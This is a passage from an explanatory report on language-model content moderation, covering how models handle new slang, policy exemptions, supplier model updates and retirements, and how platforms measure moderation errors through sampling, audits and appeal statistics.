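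One expression was "let him cook", which encourages someone who is doing well but can also mock someone who is about to fail. Another was "Is it acoustic?", which sounds like a question about a guitar but mocks someone as autistic. For each expression, the researchers assessed whether a person or model could explain its basic meaning, say how the meaning varied between platforms, and identify possible harm:

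| Group or model | Basic meaning | Variation between platforms | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users aged 11–14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Claude | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 58% | 42% | 33% |

The models identified harm about as well as the moderators did, so a platform that replaced these moderators with one of these models would already have been missing much of the abuse before the switch. The models did best on openly hostile expressions, where GPT-4 scored 72%, and worst on expressions that had become harmful over time, where it scored 38%.

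The young users' lead is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Mehta and Giunchiglia scored the models against interpretations that young users had validated. With only 12 moderators, differences of a few points mean little. The models saw each expression without the surrounding conversation, which is the context they use best. The models also had to list possible harms, so the results are weak evidence of how often they would flag a friendly "let him cook".

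Newer models would probably do better on these 100 expressions, which are no longer new. A fair test of a current model would use this year's slang.

### How performance changes from year to year

Kim and colleagues tested how well models define words from successive years. The table shows results for words that they collected from the web, with the month of each model's training cutoff:

| Year of first known use | GPT-4o (Oct 2023) | GPT-5 (Sept 2024) | Claude Sonnet 5 (Jan 2026) | GPT-5.6 sol (Feb 2026) |
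|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 37% | 65% | 58% | 69% |
| 2021 | 15% | 58% | 42% | 64% |
| 2022 | 7% | 46% | 34% | 56% |
| 2023 | 17% | 35% | 32% | 56% |
| 2024 | 8% | 28% | 30% | 57% |
| 2025 | 3% | 23% | 26% | 42% |
| 2026 | 4% | 24% | 16% | 26% |

Newer models have narrowed the gap for words that are a few years old. GPT-5.6 sol defined 57% of the words from 2024, twice as many as GPT-5. But it defined only 26% of the words from 2026, hardly more than GPT-5, which had no training text from that year. Both models presumably guessed some meanings from the parts of the words, as one can with the Korean word for "heat-wave pauper". Kim and colleagues compared five models over time, and each defined between 13% and 30% of the words from its own cutoff year.

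The test required answers that closely matched the reference definition and gave the models no context, so moderation errors would not rise as steeply as these scores fall. *KoNeoBench* (2026), a separate test of Korean vocabulary, also found that models scored lower on more recent words, and that they scored much higher when given examples of the words in use.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues measured hate speech detection on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 to 0.60. Changes in the mix of posts probably explain most of the fall. The model's training cutoff can't explain it, because its training data extends to October 2023.

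The results of another model show how the mix changed. FLAN-T5-small scored zero on hateful posts in every year, so it presumably labelled everything as harmless. The F1 on harmless posts for a model that does this is

F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

where q is the share of posts that are harmless. Its scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 imply that this share rose from about 50% to 71%. As hateful posts became rarer, precision would have fallen, and F1 with it. Combined with GPT-4o's published scores, these shares imply that it caught about 80% of hateful posts in both years. The share of harmless posts that it wrongly flagged rose from about 30% to 36%. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that GPT-4o did not miss more hate in the later posts.

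A second experiment in Hatevolution isolates the effect of new words. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recent expression that meant the same, so the models' verdicts should not have changed. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9.4% of the sentences, and GPT-3.5 on 14.9%.

*HALTT* (2026) summarises earlier research in which older hate speech classifiers did much worse on text written long before or after their training data. None of the tests described here measures how a current language model's moderation errors grow with each month after its training cutoff.

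### Watching for new terms

A platform has to learn that a term is spreading before anyone can tell the model what the term means. Kim and colleagues built a program that finds new Korean words. It extracted 3.9 million candidates from 12.8 million documents and ranked them by their resemblance to words already known to be new. Only 19% of the top 2,000 were new, so language models checked candidates against dated examples of their use. A human annotator agreed with 95.5% of a sample of the words the program accepted from documents and the web.

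A platform could run such a search every day. It would mainly take up people's time, because someone has to decide which new words matter for the policy, and most don't. A harmless fad can also look suspicious just because it spreads fast. If moderators put the name of a new dance on a watchlist, they may start flagging people who do the dance.

The program would find "rizz" but not "gammon". Kim and colleagues left out old words with new meanings because it is hard to tell when a new meaning became established.

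Measuring overall changes in the text can also miss a growing problem. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, trained a small classifier on earlier comments and tested it on comments from 2017. Their measure of overall change was 0.08, far below the alarm level of 0.30, but attacks on people's identity had become more common, and the share of all comments that were toxic but missed had risen by 1.2 percentage points. A platform can detect such a rise by having people regularly label a sample of posts, including ones the model passed, but this takes more of reviewers' time.

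### Adding a glossary to the prompt

Once moderators understand a term, they can add an explanation to the model's prompt. This is cheap and takes effect within minutes, but someone has to write the explanations and remove them when they go out of date. Longer prompts also cost more to process.

An entry that gives only the abusive meaning of a phrase can lead a model to flag harmless uses. Suppose users post 10,000 comments a day containing "let him cook", and 200 of them are bullying. If the entry reads "mocking phrase used to bully" and the model flags every use, it will catch the 200 violations and wrongly flag 9,800 permitted comments. A better entry would read, "Usually encouragement. Can be mockery if the person has just failed. Check the replies. Also used literally, about cooking."

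The closest evidence comes from Firoozfar and colleagues, who gave GPT-5.4 a guide to 11 ways of disguising words, such as respelling them or replacing them with emojis. With the guide, the model found 62% of the coded expressions, up from 48%, but the share of its marked expressions that were actually coded fell from 79% to 71%. On a set of Chinese restaurant and shop reviews from Google Maps, the same guide raised its accuracy from 58% to 70%. Some older guides that covered fewer tricks made GPT-5.4 less accurate on English posts than having no guide. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend their guide for initial screening but warn against using it to remove posts automatically.

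A glossary may also help more with new words than with familiar ones. When KoAGE tested models on how words were formed, definitions raised their scores by 11 percentage points for words newer than the models' training cutoffs, but by only 3 points for older words. This only hints that an entry for "rizz" would help more than one for "gammon", because identifying a word's parts is a different task from judging an insult.

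### Asking the people who use the words

The young users in Mehta and Giunchiglia's study would be much better than moderators at labelling comments by people their age. A platform could pay such users to label recent posts, and use the labels to test the model, retrain it or update a library of past cases like the one Lu and colleagues built. Collecting the labels would probably take days or weeks. Recruiting the users would also cost money, and children would need their guardians' consent.

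Members of a group can be wrong about how other people use a word. A gamer may label "let him cook" as encouragement because the gamer's friends use it that way. Insiders may also excuse insults that their group aims at outsiders. Birdwatchers who call a walker in a red coat a "Labrador" may label the word as harmless teasing, but the walker may disagree. A platform can reduce this problem by asking people from several groups to label a term, including the people it is used against.

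### Looking words up on the web

Kim and colleagues let three models search the web for words newer than their cutoffs. The table shows how many words each model defined correctly:

| Model | Word alone | With one sentence | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 23% | 42% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 42% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15% | 17% | 52% |

Search helped far more than a single example. It needs no new training and works as soon as someone has explained the word online. The models made between 1.8 and 5.8 searches for every five words, which would be expensive on millions of posts. A platform could save money by searching only when a post contains an unfamiliar word, but the model might then miss new meanings of familiar words, such as "gammon".

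Forty-six of the words appeared after all three models' training cutoffs, and for nine of these, none of the models found the right definition. For two of the nine, at least one model had already worked out the meaning from a sentence that used the word. Private slang is likely to be harder still, because groups such as the birdwatchers have probably not published definitions of their terms. A search may also find an older word with the same spelling, or a false definition that someone posted to protect a coded term.

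### Retraining

A platform can update its existing model with recent examples or replace it with a newer one. Xin and colleagues updated their small classifier with 800 recent comments, chosen mainly because it had classified them wrongly or with low confidence. Recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8%, and accuracy from 81.5% to 83.3%. With 800 randomly chosen comments, recall rose only to 85.0%. That comparison is weak evidence, because the published error rates imply that the share of toxic comments differed between tests that should have used the same test set.

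An update of this size needs little computing power, but people have to label the examples first. Too many examples of a new insult could also teach the model to flag every use of the word. Xin and colleagues tried to prevent this by reserving a quarter of the examples for harmless comments that the classifier was likely to flag.

Replacing the model takes longer, since the platform has to wait for a new one and test it. The replacement will recognize more of last year's slang, but still few of the newest words. A cheaper replacement may recognize less slang than the old model. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has training text up to March 2026, but it defined 33% of the words from before its cutoff. Gemini 3 Flash, whose text ends in January 2025, defined 65%. Switching the first stage of a cascade to a newer small model could therefore make that stage worse at recognizing slang.

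## When the policy or the model changes

Suppose a platform bans insults, and someone posts, "I left my keys in the fridge again. I'm such a numpty." ("Numpty" is British slang for a silly person.) The system removes the post, the user complains, and the platform adds an exemption to its policy: "You may insult yourself." The same post is now permitted, but whether it stays up depends on how much of the system still follows the old rule.

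A verdict can also change when nobody has edited the policy, because the company that supplies the model has updated or retired it.

### One new exemption, step by step

Adding the exemption to the prompt takes a few minutes, but Neumann and colleagues point out that how quickly the policy can change depends on how long people need to write, evaluate and try out the new wording. The old rule also remains in several places outside the prompt.

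The first is whatever screens posts before the language model does. If a keyword filter deletes everything containing "numpty", the model never receives the post and the exemption has no effect. After a new ban, the banned posts may stay up because an early filter treats them as harmless and doesn't pass them to the model.

The second is the stock of examples. If the prompt or case library still labels "I'm an idiot, I missed my train" as a violation when the policy now permits self-insults, the model gets an example that contradicts the rule.

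A policy change can also make a removal threshold unsuitable. Suppose that 1,000 posts a day score about 0.9 and that 900 of them break the old rule. If 300 of those are self-insults, which the new rule allows, only 600 are still violations. If the scores don't change, a score of 0.9 now means a 60% chance of a violation instead of 90%, and a platform that removes everything above 0.8 would wrongly delete 400 of these posts a day instead of 100. To correct the scores, the platform needs posts that people have labelled under the new rule.

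Those labels come from reviewers, who may take weeks to learn the exemption. If the platform's test set still has the old labels, a model that applies the exemption correctly will appear to have become less accurate.

### Whether a new prompt overrides old habits

The model itself may also have learned to treat self-insults as violations. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) tried to measure how strongly such habits resist a new policy. They had two small open models sort medical claims and texts from a hate speech dataset into "remove" and "allow" without any policy. Then they gave the models a looser or stricter policy and counted the decisions that changed. The models reversed 51% to 80% of their earlier removals under the looser policies and 10% to 67% of their earlier approvals under the stricter ones.

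These figures probably exaggerate the resistance. The looser hate speech policy still bans explicit dehumanisation, so a model that keeps removing such texts is following it. But Barreto and colleagues seem to count every earlier removal as a conflict with the looser policy, and every earlier approval as a conflict with the stricter one, since the two groups always add up to the whole test set.

The same problem affects their finding that further training can make a model more resistant. When they trained one model on the stricter hate speech policy, the share of approvals it reversed fell from 48% to 21%. Judging by their figures, about 99 of the 127 texts were neither hateful nor offensive, so the model was presumably right to leave them up. It reversed its approval of at least three quarters of the others.

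General-purpose models do respond to written exceptions. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested several models on Bluesky posts, giving them increasing amounts of policy text. The models flagged the most posts when they had only short descriptions of each violation. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rates and improved F1 by up to 25%.

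Llama Guard, a model specialised in safety, had an F1 of 0.14 on randomly chosen posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and using the full policy didn't close the gap. These scores are rough because fewer than 30 of the 1,000 random posts broke the policy. Still, if a platform using such a model added an exemption to its policy, the model's decisions might change little.

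A model may also repeat new wording without applying it well. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models judge reclaimed slurs, found that adding definitions to the prompt improved some verdicts and worsened others. The models often restated the definitions instead of considering the context. A model could therefore cite the new exemption and still remove the numpty post.

### A simulated policy change at Xiaohongshu

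In November 2026, Lu and colleagues published a benchmark that tests this kind of change. It consists of 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, the same material they used to test CaseLaw, their system in which similar past cases vote on each new post. To simulate a policy revision, content-safety experts wrote four exemptions:

- painful feelings without hostility, such as missing someone
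- constructive views, such as advice on solving problems together
- legal or safety information that isn't tied to real events or controversies
- factual statements about one person that don't generalise to all men or all women

The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table shows precision and recall, averaged over the benchmark's four levels of risk, and what each system had to work with after the change:

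| System | Material after the change | Before: precision / recall | After: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | Updated case labels | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | Editable library, but no stated update | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | No stated retraining | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| Llama Guard | Original model | 58.8% / 58.8% | 50.3% / 50.1% |
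| Model with fixed examples | Old examples, kept on purpose | 64.9% / 64.9% | 54.1% / 53.8% |
| Model with only the policy | Policy text, but no stated revision | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |

CaseLaw's lead after the change is large, but the comparison may be unfair, because the results for the fine-tuned model and Class-RAG are close to what they would be if neither had been updated. The fine-tuned model was right about 77% of the time before the change, and 80% of the labels stayed the same, so without an update it should still be right on about 0.80 × 77% = 62% of all posts. It would also be right on a few relabelled posts where its old mistake matched the new label. Lu and colleagues report 65%. The same calculation for Class-RAG gives 63% plus a few such matches, and its actual result was 66%.

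The benchmark therefore mainly shows that a system performs worse when it is left out of date. To show that updating cases works better than retraining, Lu and colleagues would have to retrain the other model on the same new labels. CaseLaw would still have a practical advantage, because new labels take effect without training.

People have to produce those labels. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases in CaseLaw's library needed new labels, which would take 133 hours at a minute per case. On the live platform, moderators would look for affected cases by searching for keywords and similar posts, and could miss some. The benchmark avoids this problem because every post has a label under both policies.

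The averages also hide a drop from 90.1% to 83.8% in CaseLaw's recall on high-risk posts, where recall matters most. This is again the developers' own test of one topic on one platform. The exemptions only relaxed the policy, so the test doesn't show how well CaseLaw would adapt to a stricter one.

### When a supplier updates or retires the model

A platform that uses another company's model can often select a fixed version by a dated name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. It can also use a general name that always refers to the current version, such as omni-moderation-latest for OpenAI's free moderation service. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation*, the company plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so policies based on its scores "may need recalibration over time". If an upgrade raised the score of a harmless joke from 0.75 to 0.85, a website that removes posts scoring above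 0.8 would start removing it.

Choosing a dated version of a model only postpones the change. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it may retire preview versions with two weeks' notice. It shut down its older text-moderation models in October 2025 and will shut down the original GPT-5 versions on December 11, 2026.

If a platform has trained an OpenAI model on its own moderation decisions, the trained version stops working when OpenAI retires the underlying model. From January 6, 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new training through OpenAI's self-service platform.

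Replacing a model can change how a platform applies the exceptions in its policy. Majumdar and colleagues gave two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, the same Bluesky policy and asked them to cite the rules behind their decisions. When Gemma labeled a post rude and Qwen labeled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. A platform that switched from Qwen to Gemma could exempt fewer posts in which users insult themselves.

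Changing the model can also change the number of errors. With the same policy, GPT-5.6 wrongly flagged more than twice as many of the random posts as Gemini 3.5 did, and it caught slightly fewer of the violations among them.

### Changes without an announcement

The most systematic evidence of unannounced changes comes from *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025), which tracked what chatbots refused to write. The same models may make different decisions about what to remove from a platform. Every two weeks in the summer of 2025, the researchers asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. The pages' text stayed fixed, so changes in the refusals had to come from the models or from chance.

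Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%. OpenAI had announced neither change. Both increases were based on few pages, however, and the rise for abortion came from just two.

Dai and colleagues then ran some requests 100 times each. GPT-4.1 never repeated the page "Abortion" and never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular checks. A single check can therefore miss a refusal that usually happens. They concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased, but they had no 100-run results from before the apparent increase for comparison.

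They also tested OpenAI's moderation service, which is closer to what a platform would use. Its verdicts stayed constant between published updates. Over the whole study, 92 pages, or about 3%, got different verdicts at different times, presumably because the team included results from both an older and a newer version of the service.

More recent evidence also comes from outside moderation. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes daily tests of Claude Sonnet 5 in a chat interface. On six days in September 2026, the model gave a different date for the end of its training data, wrote longer comments and scored proposed reforms lower. This suggests that Anthropic was running a different model or configuration under the same name.

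*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared versions of models that grade essays. All five version changes altered how severely the models graded, some making them stricter and others more lenient. One update to Claude Sonnet improved a standard measure of agreement, and the next made it worse. If moderation models behave similarly, a platform can't assume that a newer version will be stricter, more lenient or even more accurate.

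### The end of Perspective

Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scoring service, will shut down on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes this to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw won't help customers move to a replacement. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that the New York Times was among its users.

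The clearest measurement of a moderation service changing while in use comes from Perspective, which Jigsaw retrained without numbering each version or publishing a list of changes. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) compared an earlier version's scores on a well-known set of prompts with a later version's. The later version moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, reducing the number labelled toxic by 49%. A website that kept the same threshold could have started leaving up many comments that it used to remove. Perspective is an older kind of classifier, so the size of this shift is weak evidence of how much language models' decisions would change.

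Some websites will probably replace Perspective with a language model. In a support thread, *Discourse Google Perspective API*, users of the forum software Discourse were already directed to a language-model feature that each community can adapt. This could let communities write their own exemptions, which Perspective never allowed, but they would also have to keep track of both their prompts and the model. Hartmann and colleagues observe that people record changes to prompts no more carefully than companies recorded changes to models.

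Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can compare future tools with it. Before the end of the year, a website could likewise score a few thousand of its own recent comments with both Perspective and the replacement. It could then use comments its moderators have labelled to choose a new threshold, instead of reusing the old one.

### How past removals shape later ones

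An outdated rule can persist when a platform trains its next model on the current model's removals. Suppose the platform now exempts posts in which people insult themselves, but the model still removes 100 of them. Twenty users appeal, and reviewers restore their posts. If the platform treats the other 80 removals as correct, its next training set will contain 80 self-insults labelled as violations and 20 labelled as permitted. The next model will then learn the old rule, even though the data was collected after the rule changed.

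The users' reactions could strengthen this effect. Some of the 80 may stop joking about themselves, and others may write "numpt1e" to avoid the filter. The platform would then see fewer ordinary self-insults that it could label correctly, and more oddly spelled ones that look suspicious.

Researchers have measured parts of this loop. As described earlier, classifiers trained on Reddit moderators' past removals learned to flag harmless comments containing the word "mod", which shows that a model can reproduce questionable removals from its training data. Those removals came mostly from people and older tools. Other research has documented the disguised spellings people use to get around moderation.

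Hartmann and colleagues describe a related loop among researchers. They found 29 papers that used Perspective to remove toxic text from the training data of language models, and 61 that used it to evaluate such models. If Perspective wrongly flags text in a dialect as toxic, the filtered data will contain less of that dialect, and an evaluation with Perspective won't reveal the mistake. There is evidence for individual steps of this loop, but Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their case for the whole loop rests on qualitative evidence and their literature review.

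The claim that moderation by language models discourages people from posting permitted speech rests mainly on argument so far. It is plausible, since a user who loses an account over a joke has a good reason not to repeat it. But the research described here doesn't measure what users refrain from writing. The trial on Nextdoor, where a classifier hid offensive content from the newsfeed, found no change in user behaviour. Those users may not have noticed that their posts were hidden, so a visible removal or suspension could have a stronger effect.

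A platform can weaken the loop by recording whether a person or a model produced each label, and by not assuming a removal was correct just because no one appealed it. It can also have people label a random sample of posts, including removed ones, without telling them what the model decided.

### Testing and releasing a change

Platforms publish little about how they test changes to their moderation. The following procedure applies ordinary software practice to the problems above, whether the change is a new exemption or a new model:

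1. **Give every version a number.** The platform records the policy, prompt, model, thresholds and case library as one numbered version, and stores that number with each decision. If a user appeals in March against a removal from January, staff can then see which rule and model were responsible. Where possible, the platform uses a dated model instead of a general name.

2. **Keep a fixed set of test posts.** Software developers call this a regression set, because it reveals when something that used to work has stopped working. It should include close pairs, such as "I'm such a numpty" and "You're such a numpty". When the policy changes, people relabel the affected posts and keep the old labels for comparison. The platform runs borderline posts several times and checks individual verdicts as well as the average. If a new model fixes 30 errors in 1,000 posts and makes 30 new ones, its accuracy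 stays the same, but 60 verdicts have changed. A separate sample of recent posts is also necessary, because a fixed set won't contain new slang.

3. **Run the new system beside the old one.** Both judge live posts, but only the old system's verdicts take effect. Suppose they disagree on 5,000 of a million posts. Reviewers judge 500 of these without knowing which system gave which verdict, and side with the new one 300 times and the old one 200 times. The new system would then make about 1,000 fewer errors per million posts. This comparison can't reveal errors that both systems make, so reviewers should also check some posts on which they agree.

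4. **Release it in stages.** The new system first makes decisions for perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Rare violations need a longer trial. If the platform normally removes 200 threats a day, a 1% release will produce about two such removals a day, and it will take 25 days to collect 50. Appeals also arrive late, so a quiet first day is weak evidence that the change works.

5. **Prepare to go back.** Before the release, the platform decides which results would make it return to the old version, such as a doubling of wrongful removals in the sample that reviewers check. Going back also means restoring posts, cancelling penalties and keeping the faulty removals out of the next training set. It is possible only while the old model still exists. A platform that replaces the original GPT-5 on December 10 will normally have one day to change its mind, whereas one that runs an open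 model on its own computers can keep the old version for as long as it likes.

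## How errors are measured

A platform can count its errors only after someone has decided the right verdict on each post. Researchers call this verdict the ground truth, although in moderation it is always somebody's judgment.

### One comment, four right answers

On a forum that bans insults, a user might comment "Nice parking, genius" under a photo of a car that takes up two spaces. A model puts the probability of a violation at 0.7 and removes the comment. The person who wrote the rule would permit it as mild sarcasm. Six of ten trained reviewers call it an insult. One of the forum's moderators agrees with the removal, but another restores the comment an hour later.

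| Ground truth | Right answer | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's label | Permitted | Wrong |
| The reviewers' majority vote | Violation | Right |
| The community's final decision | Permitted | Wrong |
| The spread of opinion | 60% say violation | Off by 10 points |

An expert's label is closest to what the policy's author meant, but experts are scarce and may disagree with each other. A majority vote among reviewers removes most careless mistakes. If three reviewers each get 10% of posts wrong, independently, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. Voting doesn't help when the reviewers share a misunderstanding, perhaps because the same person trained them all.

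A community's final decision is the natural standard for its own rules, and *The Gray Area*, a study of disputes between Reddit moderators, used it. But that decision may depend on which moderator looked last. An alternative is to record how reviewers' opinions were divided. If ten reviewers split six to four over a comment, this record preserves the disagreement and shows that no verdict can match more than six of them. The forum still has to keep or remove the comment, so someone must decide how much agreement is enough.

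Companies sometimes combine these standards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses language models to measure violations. Before a model can measure violations of a policy, it must perform well on examples labelled by policy experts and produce results close to those from majority votes of three people. At Meta, two people may label the same post, with a third to settle disagreements, according to the company's *Precision* (2025).

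Whichever standard a test uses, wrong labels distort its scores. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and a model that has learned the labellers' mistakes can score higher.

### Benchmarks and paired cases

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled posts that anyone can use to compare models on identical material. The scores apply only to that mix of posts. Most benchmarks contain a far higher proportion of violations than a live platform does, so their precision figures don't apply there. A published benchmark also goes out of date, and its posts may enter the training data of the models it is meant to test.

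Paired cases are better for finding the cause of an error. The two posts in each pair differ in one feature. For example, one post might be "The Danish family upstairs plays the tuba at midnight" and the other the same sentence about a Nigerian family. Suppose a system flags only the Nigerian version in 60 of 1,000 such pairs and only the Danish version in 10. The flagging rates differ by just five percentage points, but 70 pairs got inconsistent verdicts. Hartmann and colleagues used this method in their audit of five moderation services by swapping the names of groups.

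Paired cases can't show how often people write such posts. A system could treat every pair consistently by flagging both versions, so the test also needs correct labels.

### Sampling what users see

To estimate prevalence, a platform takes a random sample of views and has people or models label what was on the screen. Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The sample includes violations that no user reported and no system caught, which is its main advantage over counts of removals or reports. At Pinterest, prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

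The difficulty is that violations are rare. If 0.1% of views are of violating posts, a random sample of 10,000 views contains about 10. To estimate the prevalence to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, a platform would need to label about

1.96² × 0.001 ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 384,000 views

Pinterest reduces this number by choosing posts with unequal chances:

chance of selection ∝ views × (risk score + a small constant)

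The risk score comes from the models Pinterest uses for enforcement. A post that is ten times as likely to be sampled counts for a tenth as much in the estimate, so the estimate isn't biased towards risky posts. The small constant gives posts with very low scores some chance of selection, because they may include violations the enforcement models missed. If the chances of selection vary too much, however, a few posts dominate the estimate and make it less precise.

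A language model then labels the sample. Dobi and colleagues report that this takes about a fifteenth of the time of human review and costs less than a tenth as much, which lets Pinterest measure prevalence every day. But the model's own errors affect the result:

measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

Here r is the model's recall and f is the share of permitted posts it wrongly labels as violations. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, recall is 90% and f is 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost double the true figure. Without false positives, it would be 0.09%. When violations are rare, false positives therefore distort the estimate much more than misses do.

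If the platform knows r and f, it can correct the estimate:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f)

Pinterest normally leaves its figures uncorrected and, as a rule of thumb, applies the correction only when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. It also treats a sudden rise as suspect until it has relabelled the same posts and experts have reviewed those that most influenced the result. Dobi and colleagues add that the false positives are usually borderline posts, so even an inflated figure reflects posts that users may have disliked.

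Human labels can shift too, as they did when Meta changed its reviewers' training in 2025. A company could measure such a shift by having the newly trained reviewers relabel the previous quarter's sample.

Prevalence is an average, so even an accurate figure doesn't show how exposure varies between users. Among people who each view 1,000 posts a week, a prevalence of 0.08% could mean that nearly everyone sees about one violation, or that one person in a hundred sees 80 and the rest see none. Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the UK's communications regulator, noted that the published figures showed little about how exposure varied by age, demographic group or country.

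### Sampling what the platform removed

To estimate precision, a platform has people review a random sample of its removals. This measures wrongful removals directly but can't reveal missed violations, because those posts were never removed.

In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Meta said that about one in ten of its removals was wrong, and that it had wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all pieces of content. Both figures describe the same errors, but the second would fall if people posted more harmless content, even if Meta made just as many mistakes. The news aggregator Particle News gives Meta's totals for that quarter as more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or over 570,000 a day across the two.

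Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that totals like these have to be calculated separately for each kind of violation. Suppose a platform removes 300 million posts for spam with a precision of 95%, and 8 million for violence and incitement with a precision of 70%. It makes 15 million mistakes on spam and 2.4 million on violence. Its overall precision is 94.4%, close to the figure for spam, because most of the removals are for spam. Applying that overall figure to the violence removals would give an estimate of about 450,000 mistakes, less than a fifth of the real number.

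An overall average can hide poor accuracy in one language. A system that correctly judges 97% of 900,000 English posts and 77% of 100,000 Swahili posts is 95% accurate overall. Publishing results by language solves this only if the samples are large enough. If reviewers check 40 removals in a language and find 4 mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 23%. A platform therefore has to sample posts from smaller languages and communities at a higher rate than posts from larger ones.

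Results also need to be broken down by time period. A fault that doubles wrongful removals for two days may barely change a quarterly average, even though the affected users will notice it.

### Why the overturn rate is misleading

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the platform reverses. It is often the only information outsiders have about mistakes, but it is a poor measure of how common they are.

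Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts. Users appeal against 500 of the removals, and the platform reverses 200, an overturn rate of 40%. Even if every ruling on appeal is correct, nobody has checked the other 9,500 removals. If all of those were right, the platform made 200 mistakes:

200 ÷ 10,000 = 2%

If all of them were wrong, it made 9,700:

(200 + 9,500) ÷ 10,000 = 97%

The true error rate could lie anywhere between these two figures.

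A random audit narrows the range considerably. Suppose reviewers examine 400 of the 9,500 removals that nobody appealed and find 20 mistakes, or 5%. That suggests about 475 mistakes in all 9,500. Adding the 200 reversals gives 675, an error rate of 6.75%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true rate is probably between 5% and 9%. The overturn rate was about six times the estimated error rate because users appealed mainly when they had a good case. On another platform, the overturn rate could be lower than the error rate, for example if most people with a good case didn't appeal.

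Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that people and groups differ in how likely they are to appeal. If one group rarely appeals, wrongful removals of its posts will hardly show up in the overturn rate.

Appeals can still help detect a rise in errors. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled. Davy reasonably takes this as a sign that wrongful enforcement had increased, though the figures don't show by how much.

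In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook urged the company to publish precision and recall, and not to use reversals on appeal as its only public measure of accuracy. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such figures. It first published its global precision in December 2025.

### What Meta's accuracy claims could mean

In November 2026, Meta told the Guardian that in its latest tests, its more advanced AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations (Dupré quotes the full statement). Meta had given the same 13% figure in July, so the "latest tests" may not have been very recent.

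The claim sounds precise, but it is compatible with quite different results. Imagine that human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, of which 900 are violations and 100 are permitted. The AI system finds 10% more violations, or 990. The number of permitted posts it removes depends on what Meta counts as a mistake:

| Meaning of "13% fewer mistakes" | Permitted posts the AI removes |
|---|---|
| The number of wrongful removals is 13% lower | 87 |
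| The share of removals that are wrong is 13% lower | 94 |
| Wrongful removals and missed violations together are 13% lower | 138 |

The last row assumes that the posts under review contained 1,200 violations. In that case, the human reviewers missed 300 violations and wrongly removed 100 permitted posts, making 400 mistakes in all. The AI misses 210 violations and makes 348 mistakes in all, so it can wrongly remove 138 permitted posts, 38 more than the human reviewers, and still make 13% fewer mistakes. Meta's wording, "when enforcing against violating content", suggests that it counts only wrongful removals as mistakes, but the wording is not conclusive.

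In March 2026, Meta said that in early tests its AI systems caught "two times more" adult sexual solicitation than its review teams, with a rate of mistakes more than 60% lower. If 10% of the teams' removals were wrong, less than 4% of the AI's would be. For every 900 violations the teams caught, they would make 100 wrongful removals, while the AI would catch 1,800 violations and make fewer than 75 wrongful removals. If "two times more" means three times as many, the AI would catch 2,700 violations and make fewer than 113 wrongful removals.

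Outsiders would need to know several things to interpret either claim:

- What was the baseline rate? A 13% improvement reduces an error rate of 10% to 8.7%, but an error rate of 1% only to 0.87%.
- Which categories did the tests cover? Solicitation may be much easier to recognise than harassment. For the same reason, the drop from 60% to 13% doesn't show that the systems got worse.
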